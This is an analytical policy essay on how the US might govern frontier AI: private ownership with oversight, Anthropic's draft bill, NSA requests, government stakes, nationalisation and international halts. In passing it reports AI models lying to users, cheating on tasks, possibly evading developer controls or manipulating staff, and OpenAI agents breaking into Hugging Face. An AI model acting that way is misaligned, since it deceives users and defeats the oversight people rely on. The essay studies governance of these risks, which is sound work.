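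Otherwise, officials have to rely on what the companies say their models can do. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Axios that the companies had good reasons for raising alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", which he saw as a further reason for the government to be able to evaluate the models itself. His argument is convincing, but it does not require an intelligence agency to be in charge. A finding that a particular American company was close to transformative AI would affect that company's value and give its competitors a reason to demand government action. Analysts would therefore face pressure both to exaggerate the finding and to suppress it. Requiring a civilian agency and the NSA to reach separate conclusions would make it harder for a president to control the answer.

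## Leaving AI in private hands, with government access or control

If officials concluded that an American company was close to transformative AI, they could leave it alone, require more information from it, or direct parts of its work without taking ownership. Supporters of private ownership disagree about how much control the government should have.

### The case against government control

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes one of the broadest arguments against state involvement. Thierer opposes outright government ownership, as well as the equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" that Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed with AI companies.

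Thierer argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many firms try different things. If the state part-owned the leading developers, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He expects this would reduce competition and weaken America's position against other countries.

Thierer also thinks officials with influence over AI developers would use it to shape what models tell people, much as the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He adds that Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. But Carr did this as a regulator, without the government holding a stake in the broadcasters, so the example also counts against giving officials broad power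 to license AI models. Thierer does accept taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

Technology companies have a financial interest in this view. *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, published by one of their trade groups, NetChoice, credits American success to "permissionless innovation paired with regulatory humility".

The argument works best when mistakes are small enough for firms in a market to learn from them. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that opposition to any regulation usually depends on doubts about how capable AI will become. A government that had judged transformative AI imminent would no longer have those doubts. Hardly anyone would defend a free market in nuclear weapons, and Winter and Bullock expect transformative AI to have military uses that may be as important.

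### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid strict rules for now but prepare to regulate quickly and competently. They assume transformative AI could arrive within ten years and nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume it will need some government oversight, and governments will take years to build the capacity to provide it.

They call the strategy radical because they would spend almost any amount of money on it. In their view, a measure would be worth paying for even if there were a 95% chance that the money was wasted. Take a $10 billion programme with a 5% chance of success. It breaks even if success is worth:

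$10 billion ÷ 0.05 = $200 billion

That is less than 1% of annual American economic output, and a small gain if the technology is as important as the industrial revolution. The calculation leaves out any harm the programme might do, so Winter and Bullock would still reject measures that significantly slowed innovation.

Winter and Bullock's first priority is for the government to get information from AI developers. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

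They would add independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who told the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the company had broken no law. The bill could cover engineers whom California's special protection leaves out.

Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update. A 2024 California bill, later vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature. Governments could also pass rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a company might have to admit inspectors once its own measurements showed that AI had doubled the speed of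 its research.

People who want strict limits immediately would find this too weak. Winter and Bullock reply that limits in democracies might not reduce the overall danger, because authoritarian states would probably continue the research. They add that governments have been bad at predicting technology. For example, the personal computer almost immediately made Congress's 1992 law on home audio recording mostly obsolete.

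Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect slow-changing institutions to limit the pace of AI's effects, and they also call for institutional reform. They consider societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better-defended hospitals and power grids would also help against a foreign or stolen model, when rules on American companies could not guarantee protection.

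Radical optionality may have been proposed too late. In their April 2026 essay, Winter and Bullock wrote that governments would probably lose the chance to respond proportionately if they waited until the risks were unmistakable. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecast, governments will have had at most 20 months to carry out a plan meant to take years. Winter and Bullock accept that substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing, but an unprepared government would have to write it in a hurry.

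### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants to make it harder for governments to seize AI companies. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a system in which one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world can buy their shares. He thinks current arrangements already roughly resemble this, so he mainly advises resisting proposals such as nationalisation.

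His main illustration is a single American company called AGI Corp. All its shares entitle their holders to profits, but they carry one, ten or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the company could restrict the others to founders or to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The company would spread its data centres across several countries so that no single government could easily seize them all.

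The American government could still block unsafe products, halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety and security standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom hopes that powerful investors would defend the company's property rights to protect their money, and that a rival state with a share of the profits would be somewhat less willing to race.

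He also argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American national project. He compares them with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared the benefits of a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be:

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

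Bostrom estimates that global stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and ownership of one AI company could be more concentrated than stock ownership in general. Still, the comparison is a fair reply to the assumption that public ownership by one country would spread the benefits more widely.

The government would find its promises hardest to keep when they mattered most. A president who heard that transformative AI was a year away would want more options, and Bostrom asks the United States to give some up in advance. American agencies that accuse Chinese companies of copying American models would also be unlikely to welcome a 20% Chinese stake in the leading developer. The regulatory half of the proposal is more practical because it would let the government stop dangerous work without owning the company.

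### Soft nationalisation

Thierer uses "soft" nationalisation to mean government shareholdings and profit-sharing, while the researchers who developed the idea mean any gradual increase in government control. They present it as a forecast rather than a recommendation, and expect American officials to add controls as national security worries grow and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

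They list 13 groups of policy levers, most of which range from mild to severe. The table gives five examples.

| Area | Mild control | Severe control |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Reports on incidents and key measurements | Officials permanently based at the company |
| Management | Government advisers | Government appointment of executives |
| Development | Disclosure of large training runs | A ban on training runs above a set size |
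| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A government agency as the only distributor |
| Staff | Limits on sharing sensitive information | Compulsory work for the government |

The central argument for leaving AI in private hands is that a government can control what it cares about without owning the company. American officials would be most concerned about hacking, weapons and keeping the technology from China, and would gain little from running a consumer chatbot business. Taking over Google or Microsoft would mean dealing with companies worth more than $1 trillion each, whose AI work is closely tied to their other products.

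Critics reply that such obstacles matter only while officials regard AI as a fairly ordinary industry. If a government seriously believed that superintelligence was near, it would probably find the money and legal authority to act. It might nationalise the companies, or control them so completely that ownership hardly mattered. Defenders of the forecast doubt that politicians would move from normal regulation to a takeover within a couple of months. They expect officials to try milder measures over two to five years, but the shorter forecasts of late 2026 would not leave that much time.

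The events of June 2026 fitted the forecast of gradual control, because the government limited who could use three leading models without buying a share in OpenAI or Anthropic. The White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI planned a staged release instead, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. A similar directive had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

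Even some investors who wanted regulation objected to how the government had done this. Mark Pincus, who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear rules but "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access to the best American models could undermine the country's strategy for staying ahead. The restrictions did not slow Chinese developers, and two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones on cybersecurity.

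### Anthropic's draft bill

A law could give companies clearer rules by stating when the government may block a model. Anthropic circulated a draft of such a law in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

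The process would have four steps:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a company and its frontier models. The company may pay them if the payment does not depend on the result.
2. Evaluators who find an imminent risk of a listed kind report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. If the department wants to block the model, it petitions a federal court and makes its own detailed case.
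4. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public.

Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and lacks the FRONTIER Act's licensing and standards. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

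Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft tells the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not set safety standards, so strengthening the rules would require another act of Congress.

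Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim also thought the proposals improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including their provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

Even so, neither the reported criteria for blocking a model nor California's reporting rules would cover faster AI research alone. To block a model, the government would need to show that one of the listed dangers was imminent, and by then it might be too late if the model was quickly helping to build a more capable successor.

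After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, and it is sensible to require court approval for a long ban. But if a model could do serious harm within days, officials should not have to win a full court case before stopping it. Congress could let them impose a short pause that expires unless a court extends it.

### The NSA's cryptography request

Officials can also simply ask a company to stop. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that during 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

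The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei reported that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. The New York Times had reported the request on 3 December. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of that story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to limit further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. At that point, neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

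Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. The companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government, consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They were not publishing their methods. They neither announced a pause nor mentioned a request for one, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

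On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause, since cryptography is only a small part of AI research. The companies could also have restricted access to their findings without stopping the work. The public statements therefore don't establish whether anyone paused, or for how long.

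A company has strong reasons to agree to such an informal request. It may share the government's concern or want to keep government contracts. It also knows that the NSA will decide whether its next model counts as a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409. But the company would have no order to challenge in court, and the public may never learn of the request.

The NSA may be using this kind of influence fairly often. VandeHei wrote that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, which he described as in some ways "a secret regulatory regime." He also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. If his account is right, an officially voluntary testing scheme has started to work like a licensing system, with no published rules for when a company will be refused.

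Informal pressure can be fast and discreet, which was useful here. The companies and the government had months to discuss the findings before the NSA publicly urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Switching early is the sort of resilience that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour, because it protects those systems whether an American or a Chinese laboratory exploits the weaknesses.

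Asking a company to stop using AI to speed up its own research would be much less reliable than asking it to set aside code-breaking. A company can give up code-breaking without losing much revenue, but it could lose its lead if it slowed all its research. Even full compliance with the code-breaking request would be weak evidence that companies would accept the research request.

### Competition and accountability

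Private companies have an incentive to take risks because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Bostrom concedes that if several companies were developing AGI and one refused to build a harmful product, another might build it instead. Informal requests are especially vulnerable to this problem. If five leading companies each had an independent 90% chance of honouring a request, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59% (0.9⁵). In practice the decisions would not be independent, because a company that suspected a rival of continuing would have a strong reason to continue too.

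Defenders of private ownership can reply that a law binding every American company would largely remove this disadvantage without the state owning any of them. Such a law could not bind China, but a government-owned project would also be racing China. Nationalisation would give more power to officials who are already making important decisions about AI in secret.

Private ownership is easier to defend than the government's current informal control over some of the companies' work. Officials could keep the details of a cryptographic weakness secret and still publish the grounds on which they may ask for a pause. They could also set a time limit on each request and tell the congressional intelligence committees which companies complied.

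## Nationalisation and a single national project

A government can own AI in several ways. It can hold shares in a company and leave the managers in charge. It can take over the company, so that officials appoint the managers and decide which models to train and release. It can also merge the leading developers into one national project with a single budget and chain of command.

The size of a shareholding is a poor guide to control. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but the shares gave it no voting or governance rights, GBH (2025) reported. By contrast, its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto certain business decisions, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (Cairo Review, June 2026) argues that it is more precise to ask who holds an AI model, who may use it and who decides on its release. A government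 could settle all three questions in its own favour through soft nationalisation, so supporters of state ownership have to explain what ownership would add.

### Federal stakes in AI companies

President Trump surprised technology executives in June 2026 by suggesting that the United States take small stakes in the largest AI companies. He told reporters that this would make the public partners in the AI revolution and "make 'em rich", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Officials had discussed companies giving up shares voluntarily, perhaps to fund a dividend for every household, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*.

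On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. The shares would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other executives had suggested that each leading American developer give 5% to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. TechSpot described the talks as early and largely conceptual. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware.

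The government acquired its Intel shares under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip production. It would probably need new legislation to take shares in AI developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A stake would also give the government a financial interest in its own safety decisions. At the time, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% public stake would lose about $4.3 billion, and officials who had promised voters a dividend might hesitate to order the delay.

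It is unclear what became of OpenAI's offer. The government's wider investment policy continued, and by 1 December it had taken stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump had also reportedly suggested investing in Nvidia. A 5% stake given to the government under Trump would pass to his successors, and in October, Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reported that progressives were already considering how to use such stakes for their own goals, with 2028 in mind.

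A stake of this size might spread some of AI's profits, but it would be of little use to a government that thought transformative AI was a year away, because 5% of the votes would not let officials stop a training run or protect model weights.

### Sanders's bill for half of the industry

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own ten times as much. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. He argues that AI depends on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the wealth and be able to slow the technology down, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

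*An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, explains how the government would get its stake. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the government, so an investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets the threshold at $200 million in yearly AI revenue and gives companies 90 days after enactment to separate their other businesses, which would be very hard for Google.

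Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and proposes paying out 5% of its value each year:

- $7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion
- $350 billion ÷ about 340 million people ≈ $1,030 each

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list that Congress supplied, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would also choose directors for each company's board. These directors would have to promote goals such as public safety and worker welfare even when this hurt shareholders, who could not sue them for it.

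With half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder proposal but not pass one. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, likewise promised the government equal representation, not a majority. If the commission's directors wanted to stop a training run already under way, a tied vote might leave the managers free to continue.

The American Action Forum objects that putting directors with the same instructions on the boards of competing companies could lead those companies to coordinate. Competition law normally bars one person from being a director of two competitors. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate how the companies compete, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. The objection is reasonable for prices, but coordination would be an advantage for dangerous research, because every American company could stop at the same time.

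The bill's two main aims could also conflict. If the commission slowed AI development enough to halve the companies' value, it would halve everyone's payment too. Voters who relied on the money might then press the commission to let the companies speed up.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders' proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026). Roll Call (2026) judged the proposal unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, although the broader idea of sharing AI profits had supporters in the industry and in both parties.

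### Confiscation and democratic control

Spencer Ackerman, an American national security journalist, thinks the main issue is who has power over AI. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he compares the technology to a weapon of mass destruction and calls its ownership a question of sovereignty. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building something that dangerous or exaggerating to impress investors, and Ackerman thinks their owners do not deserve trust in either case.

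He wants the government to seize the companies without paying for them. When some readers mistook his column for a call to bail the companies out, he rejected large payments like those France made for its nationalisations in the 1980s. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some powers over industry for national defence, though it is doubtful that the law allows confiscation.

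Ackerman's best point is that people who never agreed to a risk should have some control over it. But he distrusts the American security agencies and warns that AI companies are becoming embedded in them. A president who seized the companies under a defence law would probably put those agencies in charge of the models. The takeover would meet Ackerman's aims only if an elected body had real power over the agencies, and creating such a body could take longer than the seizure.

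### The security case for a national project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, helped popularise the idea of a national project with his essay *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had dismissed him, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. He argued that superintelligence might well arrive by the end of the decade, and that alarming demonstrations or accidents would make officials seriously consider even outright nationalisation. Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

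The fullest plan for protecting such a project is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from Gladstone AI, an American firm that works on AI and national security. It drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including researchers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators, and concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American developer. It also argued that Beijing might know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington did, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies.

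Intelligence professionals described to them how China might win from behind:

1. An American company gets noticeably close to superintelligence.
2. Chinese spies notice and steal what China needs to reproduce the work.
3. China quietly sabotages the American company.
4. Chinese companies use the stolen technology to finish first.

One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders accepted weak security because the government would punish them only lightly for it, while strict security might make them lose the race. If so, competition between American companies is part of the problem, and a single project would remove that competition. A large fine for poor security would also change the leaders' calculation, without government ownership.

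Harris and Harris want a new data centre with security built in from the start, since many existing components come from China and could contain hidden means of surveillance or sabotage. They thought the United States might need to start building a site of about one gigawatt within months. One gigawatt would power roughly 670,000 accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts each.

The claim that China has penetrated every developer comes largely from unnamed insiders, so outsiders cannot check it, but it is plausible given the charges against the former Google engineer and Chinese hackers' targeting of OpenAI staff. The case for a new data centre depends on having time to build it, and Harris and Harris acknowledge that essential infrastructure takes years. A president who launched a project only after a warning that transformative AI was a year away would therefore have to begin in the existing, vulnerable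 data centres. Tighter security at private companies would be worth paying for in the meantime, whether or not the state took them over later.

### The Manhattan Project and the railways

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a national AI project, but it built an industry that had hardly existed before, so the government had no atomic bomb company to buy and no customers to keep supplied. The US Army took charge in 1942 and hired private contractors to do much of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory.

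The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money. OpenAI was worth about 24 times that in July 2026, and the 5% stake then under discussion was itself worth more than $35 billion. Buying out every leading developer would therefore cost far more than the Manhattan Project, even before the new project trained any models. The government could avoid much of that cost by hiring the companies as contractors, as it hired DuPont.

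In December 1917, with freight jammed on its way to the eastern ports, President Woodrow Wilson put the American railways, already large private businesses, under federal control for the war. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran them as one system. Shareholders kept their property, and the government paid them a rent based on their earlier profits. The companies got their railways back in March 1920.

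The takeover shows that a government can combine rival companies quickly, use their existing staff and later return them to their owners. The AI equivalent would be a temporary order to pool compute and put the best researchers on one project. But an AI company would be harder to control than a railway because its most valuable assets are researchers, who can leave, and model weights, which someone can copy and steal. The Cairo Review adds that developers depend on cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals, so the government might have to take control of other companies' equipment too.

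Returning the companies would also be harder than it was in 1920. Once researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had worked together for two years, they would know one another's methods. The government might be reluctant to return a model that had become central to its military power.

### Safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the government could run a project safely if it created one, without arguing for or against doing so. She proposes seven features:

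- prompt reporting of dangerous abilities
- rules for pausing work
- a board with binding authority
- internal audits and a separate team to estimate risk
- a division to follow rival projects and prepare for diplomacy
- research on how to verify international limits on AI
- limits on using AI to do AI research.

Technical teams would report at regular intervals, and also whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list or "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better methods) rose by a set multiple. Under the companies' own frameworks, OpenAI tested after each doubling, Anthropic after a fourfold rise and Google DeepMind after a sixfold rise. A 64-fold increase would therefore trigger six rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule but three under Anthropic's.

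She suggests copying CRITIC for urgent warnings, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Any technical employee could order a pause. A duty officer would then stop the training run, and would have no contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them. The employee might have to justify the decision within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Toyota's factories similarly let any worker on the line pull a cord to halt production. A spy or a disgruntled employee could misuse the power, but the need for senior approval would limit the delay.

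The board would also vote before and after the main training run, before internal deployment, and before giving the model access to more systems or computing power. Before each vote, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that it is safe to continue. Approval would require a supermajority. The vote before internal deployment would fill the gap that Executive Order 14409 leaves.

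Hastings-Woodhouse expects that researchers will be able to train very advanced models before they can make convincing safety cases for them, so the project would probably have to pause. Pausing would be easier for a single project than for competing companies. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, for example, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. But a national project would still have a foreign competitor, and a president who had created the project to beat China would be under pressure to keep going. The board would need legal authority from Congress to withstand that pressure.

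Congress could pass a law requiring private companies to adopt most of the same features. Safety alone is therefore a weak reason for merging the companies, unless officials believe they cannot enforce such a law.

### Concentrated power

The most serious objection to a single project is that it might give a few people control of the most powerful technology in the world. If the government owned all the leading models, citizens, courts and legislators would have no comparable AI to check its claims or defend themselves against it. Harris and Harris support a strong American effort but warn that traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence. They want safeguards like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use superintelligence without oversight.

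The nuclear comparison is not very reassuring. The American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and the chain of command exists largely to authenticate and carry out that order. A leader could also use a superintelligence in many more ways than a nuclear weapon, including to conduct surveillance, produce propaganda and do the work of officials who might refuse an illegal order.

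Supporters of nationalisation can reply that private ownership also concentrates power. Sanders says that fewer than a dozen technology executives now make decisions about AI that affect everyone, and voters cannot remove any of them. A public project could have a bipartisan board, report to Congress and protect staff who object. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that it prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

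These safeguards would have to be in place before the project had anything worth seizing. A president acting in an emergency would probably take control first and negotiate oversight afterwards, when Congress had less leverage. Several strictly regulated private companies are safer in this respect, because a leader who wanted to misuse AI would have to win over or coerce more people.

### Lost researchers and slower work

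A project with strict security would struggle to keep its staff. Harris and Harris report that a large share of researchers at the leading American developers are Chinese nationals, and that Beijing also pressures people with relatives in China, including American citizens. Excluding everyone in these groups would deprive the project of scarce talent and might send some of it to China, but admitting them would leave much of the risk that the project was supposed to remove. The Manhattan Project faced the same choice and relied heavily on foreign-born scientists, most of whom were loyal.

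Other researchers might refuse to work for the military or resent losing shares that had made them rich. The government could offer high salaries through contractors, and if the project controlled most of the chips, people who wanted to work at the frontier would have few other places to go. But limiting their alternatives would be a poor way to win the loyalty of people who know how to build the models.

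American Action Forum thinks even government shareholdings would slow innovation, because companies would spend more effort on pleasing officials and less on pleasing customers. A full merger would also end competition between different research methods. Supporters of a merger reply that the companies duplicate much of each other's work, and that a merged project could put all their compute into one training run.

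The gain from pooling may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose three companies with equal compute merged, making possible a training run three times as large. Compute for the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so the companies would have reached that size separately after:

log 3 ÷ log 5 ≈ 0.68 years, or about eight months

If the merger disrupted research for more than eight months, it would lose more time than it saved. In the short forecasts of late 2026, either an eight-month gain or a badly managed reorganisation could decide who developed transformative AI first. Some people would welcome the delay; Sanders, for example, wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

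### The effect on China

An openly national American project would probably look like a weapons programme to Beijing. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will put security demands above a company's values. The article warns that each country could mistake the other's growing control over its AI companies for military preparation and respond with more of its own. Harris and Harris's plan would give Beijing better grounds for this fear, because they want the project to help disrupt rival projects abroad.

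They reply that the race has already begun. They cite Chinese announcements of AI infrastructure, worth about $250 billion after adjusting for lower prices in China, as a possible first step towards a nationally coordinated project. A government that owned its frontier developers could also promise to stop them as part of a deal, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project develop ways to verify such a deal.

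A state can make the same promise about private companies if it regulates them effectively. Creating a project whose stated purpose is to beat China would be a poor way to begin the negotiation. Washington could reduce the damage by offering talks and inspections when it announced the project, but it might then have to reveal more than its security officials would like.

### How far China directs its AI companies

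China's government has more control over its AI companies than Washington has over American ones, but it owns less of the industry than many Americans assume. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Officials can steer companies through cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory registration of models and informal instructions. They can also decide which companies get state-funded compute and government contracts. The agency that oversees China's central state-owned companies has pushed them to build more computing centres and support private developers. The government's latest five-year plan provides for testing AI models and monitoring the country's compute.

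The Chinese government has good reasons to stop short of owning its AI companies. The best of them depend on young engineers, open research, commercial customers and competition between several cities. A company that lost its best researchers after a state takeover could fall behind even with privileged access to chips. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy, and official plans emphasise researchers' pay and their freedom to move between companies and institutes.

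The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, are deeply involved in military work. This is only mildly reassuring, since Beijing would keep such work secret and could order more of it at short notice.

According to the article, Beijing would probably consider harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted its guidance, a model caused a serious incident, or a crisis broke out over Taiwan. It might also do so if it found evidence that American developers had crossed a dangerous threshold, or discovered that Chinese companies were training models abroad, beyond its reach. Even then, officials would probably start by demanding access to models, allocating compute directly and placing more party representatives inside companies. They would formally seize a company only if those methods failed.

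A private Chinese developer could become part of an emergency project while its name, managers and shareholders stayed the same. American intelligence agencies would therefore be unwise to treat nationalisation as the sign that Beijing had begun one. Better signs would be sudden transfers of chips to one company, new limits on foreign access to its models, or researchers from several competitors moving to the same site.

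## Slowing or shutting down frontier AI

A government might decide that transformative AI was too dangerous to build yet, whoever owned it. It could then take one of four steps, which differ greatly in reach:

- Withdrawing a released model cuts off its users. Anthropic did this in June 2026 after the Commerce Department ordered it to block foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The developer keeps the weights and can still use the model to help build the next one.
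- Halting a training run stops one unfinished model from improving. Developers save copies as they train, so they can resume later, and a saved copy may already be very capable.
- Pausing a whole national industry stops every developer in the country at once, so none of them can overtake a domestic rival that obeys. Foreign developers can carry on.
- An international halt covers foreign developers too, but each government has to be confident that the others are complying.

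The people who most want to stop AI development think only an international halt would be enough.

### The argument for stopping

The fullest plan for a halt is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published in November 2025. The paper starts from the argument in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction.

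MIRI argues that nobody knows how to give an AI model a particular goal. Training automatically sets as many as trillions of weights, and nobody can say with certainty why the finished model made a choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers have not managed to stop current models from lying to users or cheating on tasks. MIRI expects superintelligence to be much harder to control, and people might not survive a first failure long enough to learn from it.

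A reader can accept the plan without sharing the book's near-certainty. MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

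MIRI also wants to stop early because no one can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and because a model that can do AI research could help its owners get around hardware limits. MIRI openly accepts that its plan has large drawbacks. The world would give up some of AI's benefits, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse.

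The estimate of the risk is the weakest part of the case, because the surveyed researchers were guessing about machines that no one has built. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in 100,000 could reasonably refuse to give up new medicines to avoid it. But OpenAI agents did break into Hugging Face in July 2026, which was a vastly smaller example of the kind of failure MIRI expects.

### MIRI's draft agreement

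The draft limits training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run.
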